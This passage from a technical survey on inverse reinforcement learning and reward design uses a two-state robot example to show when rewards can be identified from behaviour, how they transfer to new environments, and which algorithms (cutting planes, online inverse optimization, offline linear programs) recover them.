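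Their main results allow the reward to depend on the next state as well, which leaves additional freedom. For rewards of the form r(s,a) in a deterministic environment like the robot's, where every state is reachable, the results are:

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Shaping and the sizes of the gaps |
| Entropy-regularised behaviour, with λ known | Shaping |
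| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of trajectories | At least the scale of the reward |

The robot can start in either state, so exact returns would reveal its whole reward. Staying forever returns 2a from one state and 2c from the other, which reveals a and c. The returns from moving once and then staying forever then reveal b and d. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories would leave only an unknown constant.

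Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones. In the noise model that Skalse and colleagues use, people make more mistakes when two trajectories have similar returns, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the returns are. For example, if people prefer one trajectory 73% of the time, its return is higher by about 1, in units set by the noise level. A noiseless comparison shows only which return is higher. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on having enough data to measure the probabilities.

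In a fixed environment, most of these sources are enough to compute an optimal policy, but noiseless comparisons may not be if the environment is random. Suppose a safe action always leads to an outcome worth 1, while a risky action leads to outcomes worth 0 or x with equal probability. If people say only that they prefer x to 1 and 1 to 0, we can't tell which action is better, because the risky one is better only if x is greater than 2.

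Other uses need more information. To predict how often an entropy-regularised agent will make each mistake, we have to know the gaps, so demonstrations of optimal behaviour aren't enough. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data sources that leave different ambiguities, but they find that most sources leave similar ones in a single environment. Data from several environments can help more.

### Is the ambiguity harmless in design?

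The ambiguity is usually an advantage for a designer, who has no true reward to find. For example, shaping the robot's reward (0.5, 0, 2, 0) with v = (−2, −4) cancels its optimal values and gives (−0.5, 0, 0, −3), where each action's reward is the negative of its gap. The robot can then choose correctly by considering only its next reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proves that this kind of reward has the same optimal policies as the original.

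The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, for an agent that stores its value estimates in a table, potential shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. This explains how shaping can change how fast the agent learns without changing which policy is best.

However, many natural-looking additions to a reward aren't potential shaping. In the survey's example, a soccer-playing agent earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the language-model-generated rewards it studies don't have the potential-based form, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once can change which path is best. These failures occur when the reward is outside the inverse-feasible set, so the designer can avoid them by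 checking the optimality constraints.

Skalse and Abate raise a more serious objection, which is that the agent may not find the optimal policy. The rewards (0.5, 0, 2, 0) and (−2, 0, 2, 2.5) both make the robot's target optimal, but the second-best policy is different under each. If the robot stops learning too early, it may settle for waiting in the doorway under one reward and for going back and forth under the other. A designer who cares which of these happens must also make the gaps between policies match how bad people consider each mistake, which is in effect part of the estimator's problem. Shaping is safer because it preserves the ranking of all policies, but it can still affect what the robot learns before it stops.

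### Is it harmful in estimation?

Cao and colleagues argue that it often is, citing a critique by the economist Robert Lucas. People's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a reward that merely fits their current behaviour may not predict what they will do next.

Even in the same environment, rewards compatible with the same behaviour can give conflicting explanations of it. Economists often set the payoff of one baseline action to zero in every state. If we shape the robot's reward (0.5, 0, 2, 0) so that staying always earns zero, we get (0, 1, 0, −3.5). Under the first reward, the robot seems to value being in its dock, while under the second it seems to like leaving the doorway and hate leaving the dock. We can't tell from the behaviour which explanation is right. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that this normalisation is harmless in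 static models but not when choices affect the future.

But an estimator may not need the whole reward. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) points out that even when many objectives are compatible with the data, they can all give the same value for the quantity of interest. For example, we might want to know what bonus per step would make staying in the doorway optimal for the robot. The answer is 0.5 under the reward (0.5, 0, 2, 0) and all its shaped versions, so data that determine the reward up to shaping are sufficient. Demonstrations of optimal behaviour are not sufficient, because they don't show the size of the gap.

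Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that Skalse and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no. The data fail the test even when compatible rewards lead to only slightly different results and the error would be small. Lazzati and Metelli instead measure the loss that each possible answer would cause under the worst compatible reward, and choose the answer with the smallest loss.

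Suppose each of the robot's rewards lies between 0 and 1, and we know only that the target policy is optimal. If we want to imitate the robot, we can copy its policy, which is optimal under every compatible reward. If we want to know how much its return exceeds that of staying in both states, the difference is 0.25(b + c) − 0.5a, which could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The safest estimate is 0.25, which is wrong by at most 0.25. If we instead calculated the difference from an arbitrary compatible reward, as Lazzati and Metelli say most methods do, we could be wrong by as much as 0.5.

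To make such calculations possible, one can estimate the whole set of compatible rewards, as Ahmadi and colleagues do for cost vectors. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the same approach for MDPs and studies how accurately one can estimate the set from data. One can then choose a single reward later, when its intended use is known.

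## Choosing a reward that must work in other environments

The rewards (0.5, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both make the robot's target policy the only optimal policy. In the doorway, moving is worth 0.5 more than staying under either reward. Now suppose a raised sill makes moving out of the doorway succeed only 20% of the time, and the robot receives b at every attempt, whether or not it gets out.

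Under the first reward, the robot gets nothing for trying to reach the dock, but being in the dock is worth 4. If it keeps trying, the value V of being in the doorway satisfies V = 0.5(0.2 × 4 + 0.8V), so V is 0.67. Staying in the doorway forever is worth 1, so the robot stays. Under the second reward, the robot gets 1 for each attempt and the dock is worth nothing, so V = 1 + 0.5 × 0.8V, which gives 1.67. Staying is worth 0, so the robot keeps trying. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour as long as every attempt succeeds.

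Even potential shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in one environment, can change what the robot does in another. The reward (−0.5, 0, 0, −3) is a shaped version of (0.5, 0, 2, 0). With the sill in place, this reward gives the robot 0 for trying and −0.5 for each step it stays, so it keeps trying. This happens because we calculated the shaping term from the old transition probabilities. If the term instead depends on where the robot actually lands, a failed attempt adds −1 and a successful one adds 0, and the robot stays in the doorway, as it did under the unshaped reward. Cao and colleagues note that shaping in this form preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

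### Requiring the target in several environments

A designer who knows the other environments in advance can put them all into one inverse problem. Each environment has its own transition probabilities and values v, but all the environments share the reward, so the constraints stay linear. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 environments, the linear program is still small, with 80 rewards, 200 values and 800 constraints.

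If moving out of the doorway succeeds with probability p, the robot's two inequalities become

(1 + p)a ≤ b + pc,
(1 + p)d ≤ (2 + p)c − b.

With p = 1 these are the original conditions. For any fixed reward, both sides are linear in p, so a reward that satisfies the inequalities at two success rates also satisfies them at every rate in between. This makes it easy to find the smallest change to the existing reward (3, 0, 2, 0) under the L1 norm:

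| Success rates at which the target must be optimal | Smallest total change | One such reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| 20% and 100% | 2.67 | (0.33, 0, 2, 0) |
| Every rate from 0 to 100% | 3 | (0, 0, 2, 0) |

If the designer wants the same action in each state in every environment, the 0 and −1 construction always works, because it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. But a robot with that reward would keep trying to leave even if the sill made leaving impossible, and the designer may prefer it to give up when success is unlikely. The target behaviour then differs between environments, and the constraints can conflict.

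If the robot stays in its dock once it gets there, trying beats waiting in the doorway when (b − a) + p(c − a) is positive. This expression changes sign at most once as the success rate p rises from 0 to 1. A reward can therefore make the robot try at 50% and wait at 20%, and (0.5, 0, 2, 0) already does, because the robot's preference switches at p = 1/3. But no reward makes the robot strictly prefer trying at 20% and 100%, and waiting at 50%.

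Restricting the reward makes conflicts more common. If the robot has only a position sensor, then a = b, and the expression reduces to p(c − a). The robot then tries either at every success rate above zero or at none of them. To detect such conflicts, the designer can run the single-environment margin test with the constraints from all the environments.

### Observing a demonstrator in more than one environment

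Sometimes the designer can't say what the robot should do in the new environment, but can watch someone who is good at the task. Watching that person in a second environment helps the designer distinguish the reward for an action from the reward for the states it leads to.

Suppose the demonstrator is entropy-regularised, so that the choice probabilities show how far one action's long-run value exceeds another's. In the original doorway, moving leads staying by

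b − a + 0.5[v(s2) − v(s1)].

With the sill, and with v′ for the values there, the lead is

b − a + 0.1[v′(s2) − v′(s1)].

The immediate rewards count in full both times, but the difference in value between the dock and the doorway counts only a fifth as much the second time. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in this sense. The demonstrator must pursue the same reward in both.

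*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. Each environment has a matrix that turns a list of values into a shaping term, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state. With n states, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the two matrices, placed side by side, form a matrix of rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its columns are independent. The rank can't reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. For the robot with and without the sill, the combined matrix has four rows, four columns and rank 3, so the two environments are enough.

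Watching two robots with different discount factors in the original environment is also enough. When only the discount factor differs, the condition depends on how differently the actions move the agent between states. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the same condition under which we can identify a reward from one demonstrator if the reward depends only on the state.

Cao and colleagues' theorem also allows for the case where no reward produces both policies in an entropy-regularised agent. The robot's four equations have rank 3, so such a reward exists only if the robot's choice probabilities in the two environments satisfy one extra equation. A designer who freely chooses the exact probabilities for both environments will usually violate that equation.

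Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough if the environment has an exogenous variable, one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. A bonus for every windy day doesn't change any decision, so you can't tell from behaviour whether the reward includes one. This ambiguity is harmless while the agent has no control over the wind, but it matters if the next environment lets the agent shelter from it.

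For this reason, Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker test of whether the reward will work in one particular new environment. It checks whether watching a demonstrator there would narrow down the reward any further. If not, every reward that fits the existing demonstrations leads to an optimal policy there, even though the reward itself remains unknown. If so, at least one of those rewards leads to a suboptimal policy there.

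Rolland and colleagues tried both tests on several problems. In 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, two demonstrators were always enough to identify the reward. In a grid with 400 states and changing wind, the reward was never identifiable. But after four demonstrators in different winds, adding more made no difference, and the learned reward worked for a new distribution of wind. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, the matrix had rank 552, but identification required rank 799. The reward still passed the test for a third environment with much larger fluctuations. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, two demonstrators were enough to identify it exactly.

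These results rely on knowing the transition probabilities, and small errors can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a version for estimated probabilities, in which the matrix must pass the rank test by a margin that grows with the estimation error. The results also rely on the model of the demonstrator. Rolland and colleagues say the results extend to other strongly convex penalties in place of entropy. But with some of these penalties, such as the squared probabilities in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, behaviour may give only an inequality.

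### Choosing which environments to observe

A perfect maximiser's behaviour gives only inequalities on the reward in any environment, but an observer who chooses the environments can use those inequalities to narrow down the reward considerably. In the robot example, the observer could adjust the sill until the demonstrator switches between trying and staying. If the switch comes at a success rate of one third, then (a − b)/(c − a) is one third. Halving the interval of possible success rates seven times locates the switch to within 1%.

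Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to recover a whole reward, provided that it depends only on the state. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, covers the scale of the reward, the addition of a constant, and the fact that a constant reward fits any behaviour. Experimental ambiguity remains because the agent hasn't yet faced a choice that would resolve it.

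If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, the procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Its choice shows which state has the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
2. In every other state, let the agent either stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α by halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. The state's reward is then close to that of the gamble.

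The observer can run these tests for many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 20 environments are enough.

Few observers have this much control. For an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards, whatever the agent does there. If the best possible plan uses n environments, the greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more to rule out nearly as much.

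One test of the approach used a simulated agent in a 10 × 10 maze whose walls the observer could move. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the observer used only one maze, the estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best maze and the best penalty for non-zero rewards. The agent headed for the square worth 10, which revealed little about the smaller rewards. It would choose a smaller reward only in a maze where the large one was far away.

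### Assuming that the reward has a simple form

If no second environment is available, an assumption about the form of the reward can replace it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers two such assumptions for rewards that can change at every time step. Allowing these changes makes the ambiguity much worse.

The first is sparsity, which here means that the reward changes rarely. The algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. It runs in polynomial time and finds a reward with the fewest possible changes, but it needs a lot of data. In a grid with 25 squares, 50 time steps and five true changes, it found all five changes from 8 million recorded trajectories, but an average of only 3.5 from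 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000.

The second assumption is that the reward at every time step is a weighted sum of the same few unknown features. If we write the rewards for each time step as the columns of a matrix, the matrix has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem.

They then used the learned reward in two new grids. One had walls, and the other had sticky squares in which every action failed 80% of the time, just like the robot's sill. They measured how well each method's policy predicted the behaviour that was optimal under the true reward. Numbers closer to zero are better:

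| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal under the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal under the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, copied without change | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| An earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy with one constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

In the grid with walls, both older methods did worse than copying the old policy, so a learned reward can be less useful in a new environment than no reward. The low-rank reward did well, but the true reward was built from two features, so the low-rank assumption was correct by design.

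### Choosing one reward when the evidence runs out

When several rewards still fit, the designer needs a rule for choosing among them, such as limiting the worst loss. Suppose the designer believes that either (0.5, 0, 2, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) is right but doesn't know which. From the doorway with the sill, trying loses 0.33 compared with the best policy if the first reward is right, and staying loses 1.67 if the second is right, so trying is safer. But if we multiply the first reward by ten, trying could lose 3.33, and staying becomes safer. The choice therefore depends on the rewards' scale, which the designer can't infer from behaviour.

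The circumcenter, which Omar Besbes and colleagues proposed for inverse problems with linear objectives, compares only the directions of objectives, not their scale. It is the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any compatible direction. While the incenter protects the target in the original problem by staying far from the faces of the cone, the circumcenter is close to every compatible objective in order to limit the loss in a new problem. If the chosen and true objectives both have length 1 and the angle between them is α, up to 90°, the loss in any new linear problem is at most sin α times the largest distance between two allowed decisions. At 30°, the loss is at most half that distance.

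In an MDP, however, this guarantee is useful only if the designer first limits the state values, and those limits affect the choice of reward. Without them, shaping terms can have any size and either sign, so some pairs of compatible directions are exactly opposite or arbitrarily close to opposite. No direction can then be guaranteed to lie within any angle below 90° of every compatible direction.

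Another rule is to minimise the average loss over all compatible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, regard this as a compromise between two other rules. They consider picking an arbitrary compatible reward too optimistic, while preparing for the worst one can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The designer therefore only has to find that average, called the centroid, and solve an ordinary planning problem with it.

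The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. For the robot, if we draw the four rewards uniformly at random from this range, staying in both states is optimal 13.9% of the time, and each of the other three policies is optimal 28.7% of the time.

Lazzati and Metelli remove the bias by limiting the values and gaps instead of the rewards, and adjusting the limits on the values so that every deterministic policy gets the same volume. In the centroid, the values average to zero because positive and negative values are equally common, and all actions other than the demonstrated one have the same average gap. After rescaling, the centroid reward is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other action in the states that the demonstrator visits. For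 an entropy-regularised demonstrator who visits every state, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator chooses it, which is the single-environment formula with all values set to zero.

The robot's centroid is (0, 1, 1, 0). This differs only by a constant from the construction with rewards of 0 and −1, so the robot keeps trying to leave the doorway whatever the chance of success. That policy is best if the true reward makes the attempt worthwhile. But if the true reward is (0.5, 0, 2, 0), the robot gets 0.67 instead of 1.

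Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They recorded an expert moving right across a 10 × 10 grid and then stopping. In the new grid they reversed the controls, so "right" moved the agent left. The policy from the centroid closely resembled one designed to reproduce the expert's mix of states and actions, and it repeated the expert's actions as far as it could. But an expert who had pressed "right" to reach a place on the right would now want to press "left". Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had found the log-probability reward unreliable in new environments and had added assumptions to avoid using it. They argue that this reward minimises the average error when no such assumptions are available. This is correct under their weighting, but that weighting is guaranteed to treat all policies equally only in the original environment.

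### Treating the written reward as evidence

These rules start from behaviour, but usually a designer has already written a reward and tested it in a few environments. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat this reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. The training environment contains no lava, so the designer doesn't include lava in the reward, and the robot later drives through it.

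Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. If w lists the true weights on a set of features, the probability that the designer writes the weights w̃ is proportional to

exp(β w·φ̃),

where φ̃ lists the average feature totals that an agent collects in the training environment when it follows w̃. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour in training, so both remain plausible. The agent then plans cautiously and avoids places where the plausible rewards disagree.

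The exact calculation is impractical because it compares the written reward with every other reward the designer could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first compares the written reward with a random sample of alternatives. In the second, the agent works out the best behaviour under the written reward in the training environment, then runs IRL as if it had received β demonstrations of that behaviour.

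The tests used grids with grass, dirt, targets and lava. The agent went around the lava, which the written reward left out. In another test, some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as a target on another. An agent that took the reward literally went to these squares, while the cautious agent went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the designer had no lava detector and the agent had to work from raw observations. Overall, the method did substantially better than following the written reward literally.

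The second approximation uses the written reward only to find the best behaviour in training, and ignores other information in it, such as how bad each mistake is. The minimal-perturbation formulation instead changes the existing numbers as little as possible. How well the method works also depends on the list of features and how cautious the planner is. A very cautious agent would avoid harmless terrain as well as lava if neither had appeared in training. In 2018, Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan extended the idea to a designer who writes a separate reward for each training environment, and combined these rewards into an estimate of a single common one.

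### Reporting the range of outcomes

A designer doesn't always have to choose one reward. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) proposes calculating how much an existing decision would lose in the new environment under every compatible objective, and reporting the smallest and largest loss. The width of this range is a sensitivity index. The decision is still good enough if the whole range is within the tolerance, and needs to change if the whole range is above it. If the tolerance falls inside the range, the answer depends on which compatible objective is right, and more data about the new environment won't settle it.

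The method is for stochastic optimization, not MDPs. It computes a range for how far the existing decision could fall short of optimal in the new environment. In a linear example with six possible decisions and three unknown weights, the existing decision was compatible with 40.6% of all possible weightings, at a tolerance of 0.005. When a change affected only the spread of the costs and not their averages, the range was exactly zero, so the decision was safe to keep even though its objective remained unknown. When the decision's own cost rose by 25%, the range was 0 to 0.088, which was inconclusive. When it rose by 95%, the range was 0.084 to 0.335, so the decision had to change. The upper end requires one linear program for each alternative decision, and the lower end requires one in total.

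We can do the same for the robot. Suppose it starts in the doorway, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the designer wants to keep the target policy after the sill appears. The loss ranges from 0 under (0, 1, 1, 0) to 0.67 under (0.5, 0, 1, 0). With a tolerance of 0.1, the result is inconclusive. If moving succeeded at least 82% of the time, the largest loss would be below 0.1 and the result would be conclusive.

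Observing the demonstrator in another environment can narrow this range but never widen it. For example, if the demonstrator keeps trying in an environment where half the attempts succeed, the largest possible loss at a success rate of 20% falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

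## Large or unknown environments, and checking the result

The linear program for the inverse MDP has a constraint for every state and action, and its coefficients come from the transition probabilities. Chess has too many positions to list, so the designer has to work with some of the constraints. Someone building a real robot can only estimate where its actions lead, so the constraints are approximate.

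### Adding constraints as they are needed

A cutting-plane method starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time. For reward design, it works as follows:

1. Find the reward closest to the existing one that satisfies the constraints collected so far. In the first round, this is the existing reward itself.
2. Give this reward to a planner, which finds the best policy under it.
3. If that policy has a higher return than the target, add the constraint that the target must do at least as well, and return to step 1.
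4. Otherwise, stop.

Under the robot's existing reward (3, 0, 2, 0), the planner finds that staying in both states returns 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the target policy. The designer adds the constraint 2a ≤ b + c. The smallest change to the reward that satisfies it, measured in the L1 norm, lowers a to 1. The planner then finds nothing better than the target, so the loop stops without needing the other constraint, 2d ≤ 3c − b.

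The final reward is also the closest one to the existing reward that works. Step 1 always solves a problem with fewer constraints than the full problem, so its solution can't be further from the existing reward than the full problem's solution. The loop must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies, but it can take exponentially many rounds.

To get a margin of m per action, the designer adds a bonus of m for every non-target action in step 2 and includes this bonus in the comparison. With m = 0.5, the robot's loop again ends after one constraint and gives the reward (0.5, 0, 2, 0).

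The method is most useful when the reward is a weighted sum of features. With ten features, each constraint is an inequality in ten weights, however many states there are. Its coefficients are the differences between the two policies' feature totals, which the designer can estimate by running both policies in a simulator. But if the planner misses a better policy, the loop stops too early. Planners for very large problems are usually approximate, and Chan and colleagues describe inverse methods for approximate dynamic programming as unexplored.

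### Searching near the target first

Finding the better alternative is usually the slow step. Bodur, Chan and Zhu (2022), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization: Polyhedral Insights and Trust Region Methods*, speed it up for problems with whole-number variables. They prove that the constraints don't have to come from the best alternatives and can often come from decisions close to the target. In the simple case of the robot, the target's two neighbours supply every constraint needed.

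Their method therefore searches first within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the target. It enlarges the region if nothing there is better than the target, and regularly lifts the restriction so that the search covers every decision. A second improvement stops each search after five seconds and uses the best alternative found so far. A third lets only a random subset of the variables differ from the target.

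They tested these ideas on 219 inverse problems built from 73 standard benchmark problems, with an hour for each:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Classical cutting planes | 66 |
| With trust regions | 99 |
| With early stopping | 107 |
| With both | 134 |
| With both and random subsets | 136 |

The two best versions solved 66 problems, as many as the classical method, in 2.5% of the time. Trust regions also produced stronger constraints, so problems that had needed over 250 constraints now needed about a tenth as many.

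None of the methods solved the other 83 problems. A search near the target can show that a candidate objective fails, but confirming that it works requires solving the full forward problem. Elhedhli and Okur later combined their approximate method with classical cutting planes. The combination solved all the smaller problems that the trust-region method couldn't finish in time.

### Learning from one choice at a time

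Sometimes the designer gets constraints one at a time, by watching someone make decisions. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a resident learning from an attending physician. For each patient, the resident recommends a treatment and then sees which one the attending chooses, but never sees how the attending weighs benefits, side effects and costs.

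Formally, each option is a vector of n numbers, and its value is the sum of those numbers weighted by the expert's unknown weights. The option and weight vectors have length at most 1. The learner's regret is the total value by which its recommendations fall short of the expert's choices.

No learner can guarantee an expected regret below √n. Suppose each weight is 1/√n or −1/√n with equal probability, and round i offers a choice between 1 and −1 unit of attribute i. The learner can't infer the weight of attribute i from earlier rounds, so it chooses wrong half the time and loses 2/√n each time it does. Over n rounds, the expected loss is √n.

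Recent algorithms have reached this limit, apart from a constant factor. The regret of the earliest algorithms grew like √T over T rounds. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) achieved n log T with an algorithm whose computation per round doesn't grow with T. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gave an efficient algorithm with regret proportional to n, regardless of T. The same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reached the order of √n, but with a constant of about two million and no polynomial limit on the running time. In October, Gupta and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps regret below 13√n.

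These efficient algorithms are closely related to cutting planes. The learner recommends the best option under its current weights. If the expert chooses a different option, the expert's option minus the learner's has a value of at least zero under the true weights and at most zero under the learner's weights. The learner then moves its weights in the direction of this difference. Cai and colleagues shorten later steps in directions the learner has already explored. Gupta and colleagues also do this, but cancel the shortening once the weights have moved far enough from where it was introduced.

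With 100 features, the total loss stays below 130 however many recommendations the learner makes, so the average loss tends to zero. A single recommendation can lose at most 2. But the bound doesn't limit when the losses happen, so a learner that has agreed with the expert for years can still make a serious mistake on an unfamiliar case.

If the cases arrive at random, the designer can also use the incenter, which keeps the target safely inside the cone. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves that always acting on the incenter then gives regret of order n log T.

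Suppose an expert makes mistakes, and their choices fall short of the best ones by a total of D. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) shows that the learner's regret relative to the expert's actual choices grows only like √D. Regret relative to the best choices can be as large as D, and no algorithm can avoid this in general.

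### When the transition probabilities are estimates

An error in the transition probabilities affects the constraints in the same way as an error in the reward. Suppose that, for each action, the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of the next states add up to at most η. If the state values span a range V, the expected value of the next state is wrong by at most ηV/2. After discounting, this is equivalent to an error of at most γηV/2 in the action's reward.

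Reward errors of size δ can shrink the gap between two actions by at most 2δ/(1−γ). The target is therefore still optimal in the true environment if the margin per action in the estimated one is at least

m = γηV/(1−γ).

Under the reward (0.5, 0, 2, 0), the robot's state values are 2 and 4 and its margin is 0.5, so the largest safe η is 0.25. If moving out of the doorway succeeds only with probability p, η is 2(1−p), so the formula guarantees the target behaviour for success rates down to 87.5%. The robot actually keeps trying to move out at success rates down to one third, so the formula's limit is much stricter than necessary here.

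The designer needs much better estimates when the agent is patient. With γ = 0.99, an η of 0.01 requires a margin of about V, the difference between the best and worst states. If the designer knows which probabilities are uncertain, it is usually more efficient to include the extreme cases as separate environments in the inverse problem.

### Learning a reward from recordings alone

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, can't run new experiments, and has only N recordings of an expert, each H steps long. Counting what happens in these recordings gives an estimated occupancy measure **d̂** and estimated transition probabilities P̂.

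Because P̂ contains errors, the expert's true behaviour may violate the estimated balance equations. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a total mismatch of ε_x. They also allow the expert to fall short of optimal by ε_g. A reward is feasible if its entries lie between −1 and 1 and there are values v such that

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every recorded pair (s,a),
(1−γ) μ0·v + ε_x max|v(s)| − r·**d̂** ≤ ε_g.

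These conditions can be written as a linear program. Pairs that never occur in the recordings get a reward of zero. To avoid trivial rewards, the program maximises the margin by which the expert outperforms a poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

The main theorem compares the expert with policies that visit no recorded pair more than B times as often as the expert does. With probability at least 1−3δ, none of them has a return more than ε above the expert's, where

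ε = ε_g + (1+B)γ^H + (1−γ^H)√((2/N) log(1/δ)) + B(1−γ^H)√((2|S||A|/N) log(2/δ)).

The designer can rely on a margin in total return only if it exceeds an error of this size. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.95, B = 10, δ = 0.01 and ε_g = 0, reducing ε to 0.11 requires about two million recordings of 137 steps each.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues present the theorem as covering every policy once B is large enough, but this isn't true if some actions are missing from the recordings. Even with unlimited recordings of the robot following its target policy, the reward (0, −1, −1, 0) satisfies all the constraints, because they don't apply to the two actions the robot never took. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay in the doorway and leave the dock, which is the opposite of the target. Comparing the expert with a random policy avoids this failure, since it sets the reward for staying in the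 dock to 1.

### Adding people's comparisons

The same linear program can use comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Each comparison adds one inequality, which requires the rejected trajectory to score at most ε_r more than the preferred one. The designer doesn't need a model of how people make mistakes.

A second theorem bounds the probability that the reward will violate a new comparison. With N_q comparisons, this probability is at most √(log(1/δ)/(2N_q)), with confidence 1−δ. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rewards being fitted, which makes sense only if the comparisons played no part in choosing the reward. A designer should therefore keep some comparisons for testing. If a reward satisfies all of 1,000 test comparisons, the true rate of violations is below 4% with 95% confidence.

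In simulations with 10 states and 2 actions, the linear program generally recovered better rewards from demonstrations than a maximum-likelihood method. Adding comparisons between trajectories helped further, especially when the simulated people also rated how much better one trajectory was than the other. However, one action gave a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.9 in every state, so the first was always optimal, whatever the transitions. This made the experiment a weak test of how well the method works with estimated transitions. The test with comparisons alone also favoured the linear program, because the simulated people didn't follow the model that maximum likelihood assumed.

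In 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues extended this approach to several imperfect demonstrators. Their work includes the language-model experiment with arithmetic tools. For large problems, they represent the reward and the values with neural networks and turn the constraints into penalties. Training can then violate a constraint to get a larger gap over the baseline, and it checks the value inequalities only at recorded states and actions. They do not address whether the training algorithm converges.

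### Where the guarantees stop

Every guarantee so far about the agent's behaviour assumes that the agent finds the best policy under its reward. Usually nobody can prove that an agent using neural networks does this. Such an agent has to explore. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) reports that modern deep reinforcement learning explores using heuristics, and that "little, if any" work connects these heuristics to the theory.

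Failures occur in small problems too. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains a neural agent to adjust a genetic algorithm while it runs. The agent often failed to find effective actions and got stuck with a poor policy. Making it act at random 20% to 50% of the time barely helped under the original reward. The paper then adds a constant to the reward, which can change how a neural agent explores even when the ranking of policies stays the same.

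The other limit is that learned rewards can be badly wrong for behaviour that the data don't cover. Suppose a network has learned the robot's reward correctly except for leaving the dock, which the demonstrator never did. The target stays optimal as long as the network's estimate for this action is at most 3. If the estimate is 3.5, a robot that maximises the learned reward will go back and forth between the dock and the doorway. The network can make this error and still predict the demonstrations well.

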